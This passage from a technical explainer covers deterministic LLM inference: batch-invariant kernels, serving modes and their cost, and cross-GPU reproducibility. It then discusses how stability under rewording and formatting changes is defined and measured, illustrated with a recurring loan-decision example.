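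The study compares runs on the same type of GPU, so it does not show whether an A100 and an H200 would produce the same output. The researchers also did not test their thread-order explanation for the results. But the results do suggest that a single run that records the token probabilities can show where the choice between tokens was close, without 50 repeats. For a one-token loan decision, the lender would only have to look at the probability of DENY. If the model writes its reasons first, the lender would also have to check every token before the decision.

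The study also shows why a fixed seed isn't enough above temperature zero. In the loan example, DENY covers the range from 0 to 0.7311, so a draw of 0.7308 results in a denial. If noise moves the boundary to 0.7305, the same draw results in an approval. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes the same distinction between the seed, which controls the random draw, and batch-invariant serving, which controls the numbers that the draw is compared with.

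### Making the order independent of the batch

An operator could process one request at a time, but would lose the speed of batching. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels so that they add each request's numbers in the same order in any batch. Only operations that add up many numbers need this change, and a typical language model has three kinds of them.

Normalisation adds up the squares of the numbers that represent a token in order to keep those numbers at a steady scale. The batch-invariant version always computes each token's sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches run quickly anyway.

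Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Standard software chooses among many kernel configurations according to the size of the matrices, while the lab's version uses one configuration for all sizes and never splits a sum between cores. The lab found its version about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss for the same kernels on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The kernels peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library. They attribute the gap to not splitting sums between cores and to newer hardware features that the lab's kernels don't use.

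Attention is the hardest of the three. It lets the model draw on earlier tokens, so its sums run over the whole text so far, and the server caches data on those tokens. This causes two problems.

The first concerns the layout of the cache. Suppose a kernel adds entries in blocks of 32. If it handles 128 entries together, they fill four blocks. If 80 are already cached and 48 are new, and the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached entries and two for the new ones. The same 128 entries then form different partial sums, depending on how the server divided up the text. The lab solves this by writing the new entries into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the layout is always the same.

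Attention over a long text is the other problem, because it would be very slow without splitting the sum among cores. Standard kernels set the number of pieces to keep the chip busy and divide the text evenly. For example, they might cut 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 in one batch and into a different number of pieces in another. The lab fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

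With all three changes, the 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, built on the lab's kernels and also changed how SGLang splits long prompts into chunks. Previously, the length of one prompt could affect where SGLang cut the prompt next to it. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the fixed piece size. In LMSYS's tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic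 mode produced only one in each test.

Neither program turns this on by default. SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* lists the setting as disabled unless the operator adds it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as in beta, although it now works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and the developers have checked it on dozens of models.

The cost depends heavily on the software and the workload. The table converts all results into extra running time.

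| Measured by | Software | Workload | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the first kernels | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 62% to 112% |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each way | 24% to 55% |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 4,096 requests of various lengths | 32% to 56% |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM | Four requests at a time | 118% to 150% |

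The last row may overstate the slowdown on a busy server, because Thinking Machines Lab found that its matrix kernel lost the most speed at very small batch sizes. The slowdown can be larger in reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored outputs. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a training run with bit-for-bit matching took 2.4 times as long, with some of the usual optimisations switched off. By contrast, Cankaya cites a technical report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek claims very little overhead for the batch-invariant kernels of its V4 models. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

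These modes also slow down requests that don't require determinism. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, only one of which required it. The server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode but 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them. After every few dozen tokens, the same model processes them again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next one from the check, and continues from there. The check takes little time because the model can process existing tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones one by one. Mismatches are also uncommon, and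 even in the worst workload the server recomputed only 11% of tokens. In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

Qi and colleagues keep the standard kernels and hold the shape of the batch constant. Their system pads each request to a set width and always puts the same number of requests in a group, so the kernels keep the same order of addition. This made vLLM only 5% to 7% slower on average, and the protected request gave bit-identical results in every test. The guarantee doesn't extend to groups of a different size, so an operator would have to keep the group size constant as traffic changes.

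### Agreement between machines

Even with batch invariance, different types of GPU can still produce different results. Much of the multiplication takes place in specialised circuits called tensor cores, whose order of addition and rounding rules are built into the chip and change between generations. vLLM's *Reproducibility* therefore guarantees matching results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

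Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems, using three NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. Under greedy decoding, the models' text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems in each set. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch alone altered up to 25% of outputs.

An earlier method, LayerCast, calculates with 32 bits instead of 16, which cut disagreement between GPUs to at most 0.5% of problems. More precision can't eliminate disagreement entirely, because rounding can still change which token the model picks when the top two scores are nearly tied. Reducing rounding noise tenfold makes these changes about ten times rarer.

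Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition according to the shape of the matrices and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits instead of its tensor cores. These circuits follow a published standard, so they give the same bits on every chip that implements it correctly. With ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers matched exactly on all three GPUs. All the generated text also matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the output for one problem differed by one token, but the final answer was the same. The difference came from the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

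Operators often split a large model over several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. Two GPUs produce only two partial totals, and *a* + *b* always rounds to the same result as *b* + *a*. With more GPUs, the result can depend on the order of addition, which is why LMSYS could at first guarantee determinism only for one or two. vLLM now fixes the order for larger groups as well. This makes results repeatable on a server with four GPUs, but they might still differ from those on a server with eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that add the partial totals in the same tree-shaped order for any number of GPUs, and reports bit-identical results.

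### Seeds and silent changes on hosted services

A customer of a hosted service can't choose the kernels, GPUs or batch size, and can usually set only the temperature, seed and model name. A provider that accepts a seed without running batch-invariant kernels can't guarantee repeatable output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found occasional differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions, which is the pattern near-ties would produce.

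A provider can change a model's results even without replacing the weights behind an alias such as "jev-latest". Cankaya found that major updates to NVIDIA's software libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, and that number format and degree of compression had larger effects than GPU type. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open model performs differently across providers, which may reflect differences in compression, serving software or the template that wraps each prompt.

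A template can change a model's input without anyone editing it. Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date into the model's instructions. In tests that ran past midnight, the date change caused as many as 37.6% of problems to appear to diverge between GPUs, when none would have otherwise. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. A lender using the same template would send the model a slightly different input each day, even for the same loan file.

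To detect an unannounced change, the lender has to compare new results with stored ones from an earlier date, as Suzuki's two-day test did. A single changed answer from an ordinary server is still hard to interpret, because the cause could be an update or a larger batch of requests.

On a batch-invariant server, load does not affect the output, so if a stored request gives a different output when it is rerun, something in the set-up has changed. Cankaya proposes using rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced an answer. He wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact bits that several types of NVIDIA GPU will produce, and he checked it on a complete forward pass of a small Qwen model. The approach also works without batch-invariant kernels, but the provider then has to record the batch size at every step and disclose it along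 with the hardware and software versions.

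## What stability under small input changes means, and where it must fail

Batch-invariant software guarantees that the same loan file always gets the same answer, but it doesn't limit how the answer can change when someone rewords the file. To set that limit, the lender needs an exact definition of stability. If small changes can add up to a large one, no useful deterministic rule can be stable everywhere, because at some point a small change has to switch the decision from denial to approval.

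### Stability at a point

Let *f* be the system and *x* a file. The neighbourhood *N*(*x*) is the set of altered files that the tester wants the system to treat like *x*. The system is stable at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*)

If the system decides partly by chance, *f*(*x*) stands for the probability of each decision. The definition applies to one file at a time, so a system can be stable for one applicant's file and unstable for the next. The definition's meaning depends almost entirely on the choice of *N*.

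The easiest way to define the neighbourhood is by numerical distance, such as all credit scores within five points or all texts within ten character edits, but distance does not reflect what an edit means. Changing "679" to "680" alters two characters and reverses the correct decision, while a rewritten covering letter may differ in 2,000 characters and should not affect the decision at all. Any character limit large enough to include the new letter also includes the new score.

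Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an image classifier that had a proof of stability. For 87% of test images of handwritten digits, the proof guaranteed the correct label even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the range it covered included images that should have had a different label.

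A tester can instead write a list of permitted edits, such as changing the date format, swapping two fields or adding a typing error. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 tests of this general kind from 44 papers. A list is practical because a program can apply every item to every file. But it covers only the edits somebody thought of, and a harmless type of edit can still garble a particular sentence. In that paper, an automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

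The third choice, all inputs with the same meaning, is closest to what applicants would want, because the decision would then not depend on how they write. But nobody can list all such inputs, and someone has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Comparing the new answer with the right one

Stability is measured by comparing the system's answer to the changed input with its answer to the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that other researchers compare the new answer with the correct answer, either for the original input or for the changed one. The three comparisons can give different results on the same test.

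| Change to the file | System's decisions | Compared with its old answer | Compared with the correct answer for the original | Compared with the correct answer for the changed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises from 679 to 680 | Deny, then approve | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Score rises from 679 to 680 | Deny both times | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Hardship story added to a file with a score of 700 | Deny both times | Pass | Fail | Fail |

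All three comparisons agree if the system's original answer was right and the change does not alter the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the comparison in the last column because only that one guarantees that a failure is a wrong decision. But it requires the correct answer for every changed file, which a tester with thousands of files may not have. The stability comparison is easier to run because it needs no correct answers.

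### All changes, or most of them

The definition above is a worst-case standard, under which one changed decision anywhere in the neighbourhood makes the system unstable at that file. An average-case standard measures the share of the neighbourhood in which the decision stays the same. If a tester writes 1,000 versions of a covering letter and three of them change the decision, the system has an average-case stability of 99.7% at that file but fails the worst-case standard. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) states mathematically that the worst-case standard tests only whether the average-case figure is below 100%.

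*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between the two, which allows failures on up to a chosen share of the neighbourhood. If that share is 1%, the file with three bad letters passes. Robey and colleagues argue that training a model against the worst case makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that a few rare perturbations cause much of this drop in accuracy.

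The right standard for the lender depends on who chooses the wording. The average case roughly applies to an applicant who writes one letter and sends it, provided the tester's 1,000 versions resemble the letters people actually write. If a broker can try versions on a copy of the system, the worst case applies. Even by picking versions at random, the broker would have a 50% chance of finding one that works within about 230 attempts.

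As with repeated runs, an average flip rate over many files doesn't show how the flips are distributed. An average of 1% could mean that every rewording changes the decision on 1% of files and none changes it on the rest, so 99% of files are stable in the worst case. It could also mean that each file's decision changes under one in 100 of its rewordings, so no file is stable in the worst case.

### Some changes must alter the decision

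Software testers have a general method for checking programs whose correct output they don't know, called metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Cho and colleagues write such a rule, a metamorphic relation, as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If two inputs stand in relation *R*ᵢ, their outputs must stand in relation *R*ₒ. In a stability test, *R*ᵢ means that one input is a paraphrase of the other, and *R*ₒ means that the decisions match. In one such test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a statement about a man followed from a description of him. It answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

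A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines invariance tests, which require the prediction to stay the same, with directional tests, which require it to move a certain way or at least not move the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of tests of this type in late 2019.

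The lender could use these relations:

- If someone rewrites the letter and the facts stay the same, the decision must stay the same.
- If the score rises and nothing else changes, an approval must not become a denial.
- If the score rises from 672 to 700 in a file that otherwise qualifies, the denial must become an approval.

The program that always returns DENY passes the first two relations. It even passes the directional one, because a program that never approves anybody can't turn an approval into a denial. It fails only the relation that requires a different answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the general fault as being too insensitive to changes that matter for the task, the counterpart of being too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

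Chun and Elkins ran a test of this kind by changing a fact, and report that their eight models passed 82.2% of the time. Failures were concentrated in two academic cases that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough, where the pass rates were 44.1% and 55.3%. The models passed at least 97% of the time in financial and medical cases. An unchanged decision after a sad story is therefore better evidence of sound judgment on the loans than on those two grade appeals, where the models also often failed to respond to real evidence.

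Even a good set of relations misses errors that the system repeats. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using labelled data. In roughly 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which usually points to a fault that the labelled data alone would not have revealed.

### Why every cut-off has an unstable edge

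Suppose that a deterministic rule denies an applicant with a score of 600 and approves one with a score of 720, all else being equal. There are 120 one-point steps between them. If both scores in every adjacent pair got the same decision, then

*f*(600) = *f*(601) = *f*(602) = … = *f*(720)

and the rule would give 600 and 720 the same decision, which it doesn't. At least one adjacent pair must therefore get different decisions, and the rule is unstable at both of those scores if the neighbourhood includes changes of one point. The lender's rule has its edge between 679 and 680. Another rule could have it elsewhere, or have several, but every deterministic rule that gives both answers has at least one.

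The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to any deterministic decision-maker, whether code, a neural network or a human underwriter. Widening the neighbourhood makes the lender's rule unstable at more scores. If the tester allows changes of up to five points, the rule is unstable at all ten scores from 675 to 684. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves the same limit for classifiers with continuous inputs, and concludes that proofs of stability at selected points can't establish stability everywhere.

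The argument works only if a chain of permitted changes connects a denied file to an approved one. If the neighbourhood contains only files with exactly the same meaning, no such chain exists, because each step keeps the score at 672. The coded rule can then be stable at every file, including those with scores of 679 and 680. But if the tester accepts rewordings that mean almost the same thing, small shifts in meaning can accumulate over many steps, and the argument applies again.

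Adding a third answer makes the boundary less abrupt. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) lets a model return a special label for inputs too close to a boundary, and requires only that no two nearby inputs get different ordinary labels. If the lender referred scores from 675 to 679 to a person, no denied applicant would be within five points of an approved one. The program would still deny an applicant at 674 and refer one at 675, but a one-point change could no longer turn a denial into an approval.

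When a decision depends on a single scale like a credit score, only a few applicants are near the cutoff, but with thousands of features, most applicants can be near a decision boundary. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs made up of *n* yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely, and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these inputs. They prove that for half of all inputs, changing about 1.17√*n* features is enough to produce an input that the classifier gets wrong. For 10,000 features, that is 117, or just over 1% of them.

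The reason is that random combinations cluster closely around the average of 5,000 "yes" features, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, which is 50. If 1% of combinations are errors, they are hardest to reach when they are the 1% with the fewest "yes" features. That group begins 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a typical input is about 117 changes away from it, and no other arrangement of errors would be harder to reach. This number doesn't apply to real loan files, which are nothing like random strings of features, but it shows that a low error rate doesn't by itself keep errors far from most inputs.

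### Replacing the cut-off with odds

The lender could avoid a sharp edge by holding a lottery in which the chance of approval rises with the score *s*:

P(approve) = (*s* − 600) / 120, for scores from 600 to 720

Each extra point adds 1/120 to the probability, or about 0.8 percentage points. An applicant with 679 points has a 65.8% chance and one with 680 has a 66.7% chance. No other lottery between the same end points can have a smaller largest step, because the 120 steps must add up to 1, so at least one must be 1/120 or more.

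The lottery is no longer deterministic. At a score of 660, two runs on the same file disagree half the time. It also departs from the lender's policy, since it denies 40% of applicants with a score of 672 and one in six of those with a score of 700.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a general condition for treating similar people similarly. Let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how much two people differ in the respects that matter for the task. The condition is

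*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *D* measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and it limits how fast the probabilities can change from one person to the next. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can simply be the difference in approval probability. If *d* is the difference in scores divided by 120, the lottery satisfies the condition exactly. The cut-off at 680 violates it, because the applicants on either side have a *d* of 1/120 and a *D* of 1. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version of *D* based on ratios of probabilities. The lottery fails that version at its lower end, where the chance of approval rises from zero at 600 to 1/120 at 601, an infinite ratio.

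A lender that denies everyone also satisfies the condition, since everyone has the same odds. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint and let the lender choose the probabilities that minimise its loss while meeting it. A standard optimisation method can compute these probabilities. Choosing *d* is harder. They want it to be public and suggest that a regulator might impose it, but they call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. If a regulator decided that applicants with scores of 679 and 680 were as different as two applicants can be, the ordinary cut-off would satisfy the condition.

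An obvious objection is that like cases get different outcomes by chance. Of two applicants with a score of 660, one may get a mortgage and the other may not. Under the Lipschitz condition, the lender has treated them identically because their odds were the same, but the rejected applicant is unlikely to find this persuasive. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that the same person may get a different result each time, so people can gain by reapplying. An applicant with a score of 606 has a 5% chance of approval on each application, but a 64% chance of at least one approval in 20 applications.

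The lender can stop this by computing each applicant's lottery number from the file, but Wu and colleagues show that the lender then largely fails to treat similar people similarly. Two applicants with scores of 660 and 661 get unrelated numbers, so they receive different decisions about half the time.

Their simplest alternative is to draw one number for everybody. If the draw is 0.65, the lender approves everyone whose chance in the lottery was at least 65%, which means everyone scoring 678 or more. The rule is then deterministic, and equal scores get equal decisions. Before the draw, any two neighbouring scores between 600 and 720 had only a 1 in 120 chance of falling on opposite sides of the cutoff, but now 677 and 678 always do, so the boundary argument applies in full. The total number of approvals also depends on a single draw, so if most applicants had scores near 660, the lender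 might approve nearly all of them or hardly any.

Wu and colleagues' method thus satisfies the Lipschitz condition only on average over draws that the lender never makes. For an applicant with a score of 677, its only advantage over a published cut-off seems to be the assurance that nobody chose the number to exclude people like them.

### An applicant at 679

The lender's code denies an applicant with a score of 679 and would approve the same applicant with 680. A test that allows one-point changes will correctly report an instability, but the instability comes from the lender's policy. Rewording the file is the more useful test here, and the code passes it.

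The case is different if the one-point change is a mistake in the record. Suppose a clerk typed 679 for an applicant whose real score is 680. The correct decision is then the one for 680 (the middle comparison in the table above). No rule that uses only the file can get this right every time, because an identical file could belong to someone whose score really is 679. The lender's only remedy is to check scores near the cut-off against their source. Before testing, the lender has to state whether a changed score represents another applicant or an error in the same applicant's record.

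### A paraphrase that shifts the meaning

In ordinary conversation, people would treat "I take home $5,600 a month" and "I earn $5,600 a month" as the same statement, but the difference can change a loan decision. Suppose the lender counts income before tax, and the applicant has a score of 700 and pays $2,310 a month toward debts. If the applicant makes $5,600 before tax, the debt ratio is 41.25% and the lender must deny the loan. If $5,600 is the amount left after tax, the income before tax is higher. At $6,000, for example, the ratio would be 38.5%, which is within the limit. A system that decides differently on the two statements may therefore be responding correctly to a difference in meaning.

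A single word can often change the correct output. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models could tell "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" from "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", and the model RoBERTa treated such pairs as duplicates 78% of the time. Whether a change should matter also depends on the type of output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives replacing a word with a synonym as an example of an edit that should not change a positive or negative label. Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may legitimately raise a numerical sentiment score.

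Automated checks of equivalence help, but they have the same difficulty. *SPARTA* (2025) found that "alternative expressions of the same meaning" was too broad a definition for a language model to judge paraphrases reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only if every judge model accepted it, and had people check about 1,250 pairs. Agreement was above 92% on all four datasets and above 95% on three. Even so, if a few percent of the pairs are not equivalent, they could account for a flip rate of a few percent. The study therefore repeated its analysis with stricter filters and still found inconsistent answers.

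Less careful tests produce many false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined over 900 apparent failures by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as building a perfect decision system. Under a perfect measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any with a different one. Anyone who had such a measure could classify any new input correctly by finding the most similar input with a known answer and copying that answer.

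Testers can partly avoid this problem by fixing the score, debt ratio and income first and then writing several letters around them, as Chun and Elkins did. That way they don't have to judge afterward whether two letters are equivalent, though they still have to make sure that the letters contain no other facts.

### A hardship story that contains evidence

The lender's rules exclude hardship stories, but they also require an income that matches the applicant's tax forms. Suppose an applicant with a score of 700 writes that her employer halved her hours in May and that she lies awake worrying about her children. Her worry is irrelevant under the rules, but the halved hours suggest that her income no longer matches last year's tax forms, so the lender should at least ask for new payslips. A system that approves the loan as if she had never written would pass a stability test but make a bad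 decision.

Chun and Elkins acknowledge this problem and wrote their stories to contain no facts relevant to the decision. When they later added immigration cases, they left out rules with waivers or similar exceptions, where hardship could affect the legal analysis. These choices make the results easy to interpret but limit them to stories that can be cleanly separated from the evidence. In one variation, they put the story among the facts of the case as a statement by the applicant, and the approval rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The story still contained no new evidence, so this variation tests whether the story's position in the file matters, not whether models can pick out the one relevant sentence in a letter.

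To test that, the lender would have to change the two parts of the letter separately. Removing the mention of sleepless nights should not change the decision, but removing the sentence about her hours should change it from a request for payslips to an approval.

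## How sensitivity to wording and format is measured in language models

A test of perturbation stability compares a model's decisions on two versions of the same case. This simple comparison is easy to misread, because a model that varies between runs will sometimes decide differently on the two versions even if the change in wording has no effect. The published results also seem to conflict. Typing errors and stray spaces can lower a large commercial model's accuracy by several points, yet stories of severe hardship barely change the decisions of eight other models.

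### A test from start to finish

The tester first chooses the cases. For the lender, some should have credit scores far from the cut-off, such as 600 and 750, and others should have scores close to it, where the wording seems more likely to affect the decision.

The next step is to write the variants. Here are the common types, with invented examples based on the sentence "The credit bureau reports a FICO score of 672."

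| Change | Example | How it could alter the case by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and case | "the credit bureau reports a   FICO SCORE of 672" | A space lands inside the number ("67 2") |
| Typing errors | "The credti bureau reports a FICO scroe of 672" | Two digits change places (627) |
| Synonyms | "The credit agency states a FICO score of 672" | "Credit rating" replaces "FICO score" and could mean another measure |
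| Syntax | "A FICO score of 672 is reported by the credit bureau" | A clause moves and now describes the wrong person |
| Paraphrase | "According to the credit bureau, the applicant's FICO score stands at 672" | "Stands at about 672" makes the fact uncertain |
| Option order | "Answer DENY or APPROVE" instead of "Answer APPROVE or DENY" | Another instruction refers to "the first option" |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph about a botanical garden | The paragraph mentions the applicant's job there |

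A short program can produce the spacing changes, typing errors and reordered options. For other changes, such as rewording, testers usually use a second language model. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms. To change the syntax, they used a parser to find sentences that a grammatical rule could transform, for example from active to passive, and then had the model rewrite them.

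Testers then have to check that each variant is still the same case under their chosen standard of equivalence. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a variant if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is missing. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of change type and question set. For the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words, three people also labelled 35 samples per combination. Of the judged variants, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

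Kostić and colleagues relied more on instructions, telling the model to preserve meaning and technical terms. One of their examples shows that this can fail. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and changed "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories and have no true synonyms, though a student who knew Maslow's theory could probably still find the answer.

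Finally, the tester runs both versions several times with the same settings. Alternating between them is sensible because an unannounced update to the model halfway through would then affect both equally.

### What the scores measure

Suppose ten applicants all qualify for a loan. When the lender's files use format A, a model approves applicants 1 to 8 and denies 9 and 10. With format B, it approves 3 to 10 and denies 1 and 2. The main scores for sensitivity to format give very different results for this model. Its accuracy is 80% with both formats, so the change in accuracy is zero, but its decision changes for four of the ten applicants.

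| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Accuracy with the best format minus accuracy with the worst | 0 points |
| Drop in accuracy | Accuracy on the original minus accuracy on the changed version | 0 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of cases that the model gets right with every format | 60% |
| Paired flip rate | Share of cases whose decision differs between the two versions | 40% |
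| Decision drift | Approval rate on the changed version minus approval rate on the original | 0 points |

Four of the ten applicants get a different decision, but the spread, the drop and the drift are all zero because the changes cancel out. Some researchers use "worst-case accuracy" to mean the accuracy with the worst format, which is 80% here and also does not reflect the changed decisions.

Real models behave somewhat like this one. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models on many phrasings of the same tasks and found that the same phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in the results for individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. Finding the single best prompt would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

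Drift has a direction, so it can show that hardship stories make a model more lenient overall, which affects the lender's losses. The flip rate counts changes in both directions and is closer to what an individual applicant would care about.

### Separating the effect of wording from run-to-run noise

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.9 and approves a paraphrase of it with the same probability. The two decisions then differ in 18% of pairs, the same rate as between two runs of the original. A tester who ran each version once would report a flip rate of 18%, even though the paraphrase did not change the probability of approval.

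The remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. Let *p* be the probability of approval for the original and *q* the probability for the paraphrase, with every run independent:

Flip rate between versions = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two runs of the original differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the paraphrase with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two noise rates from the flip rate between versions leaves

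Excess flip rate = (*p* − *q*)²

The excess disagreement is zero when the paraphrase has no effect, however noisy the model is. If the paraphrase lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.6, the original and the paraphrase get different decisions in 42% of pairs. Two runs of the same wording differ 33% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, so the excess is 9 percentage points.

The tester needs to run both the original and the paraphrase repeatedly. Subtracting only the original's noise of 18% would overstate the excess, giving 24%. In other cases it would understate the excess. If the paraphrase makes the model certain to approve, the two versions differ in only 10% of pairs, and subtracting 18% gives −8%. Subtracting the average of both noise rates gives 1%.

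Because the difference between *p* and *q* is squared, modest effects barely change the flip rate. A shift of ten percentage points in the probability of approval adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. For a case that matters, it is better to estimate *p* and *q* directly from many runs and report the difference.

Over many cases, noise tends to cancel out of the drop and the drift, because it doesn't systematically raise scores on the original more than on the changed version. It doesn't cancel out of the spread and the worst-case scores in the same way, because these are calculated from extremes. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.8, independently on every run, the best and worst of ten runs of the same prompt will typically be about 12 points apart. With 1,000 questions, the gap is still about 4 points. A tester who used a different format for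 each run could easily attribute the whole gap to formatting.

### From FormatSpread to the studies of 2026

The best-known early result comes from FormatSpread, a test that Sclar and colleagues published in 2024. It varies only superficial features such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh's thesis cites its finding that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Typical gaps were smaller, and the models tested are now old. The thesis also cites another 2024 study, in which Llama 2 70B Chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best.

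Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models at temperature zero to find out whether words or grammar matter more. They used three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and AMEGA has clinical cases with up to 50 points for following medical guidelines.

| Test | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from changed syntax |
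|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Replacing words with synonyms caused a statistically significant drop on MMLU in 22 of the 23 models, so noise can't explain the loss. Altered meaning might explain part of it, since many MMLU options are technical terms, as in the Maslow example. On SQuAD, where the researchers left the answer in the passage unchanged, the gap between the effects of synonym and syntax changes was much smaller. The evidence therefore seems too weak to support the conclusion that models rely on surface words more than on grammar.

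The study also reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is partly a floor effect, because the smallest models started at 13% and 26%, near or below chance, and had little accuracy to lose. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested more kinds of change on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, using multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. For each group of changes, they report the drop in accuracy from the original to the group's worst variant, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "added text" includes personas and emotional phrases.

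| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

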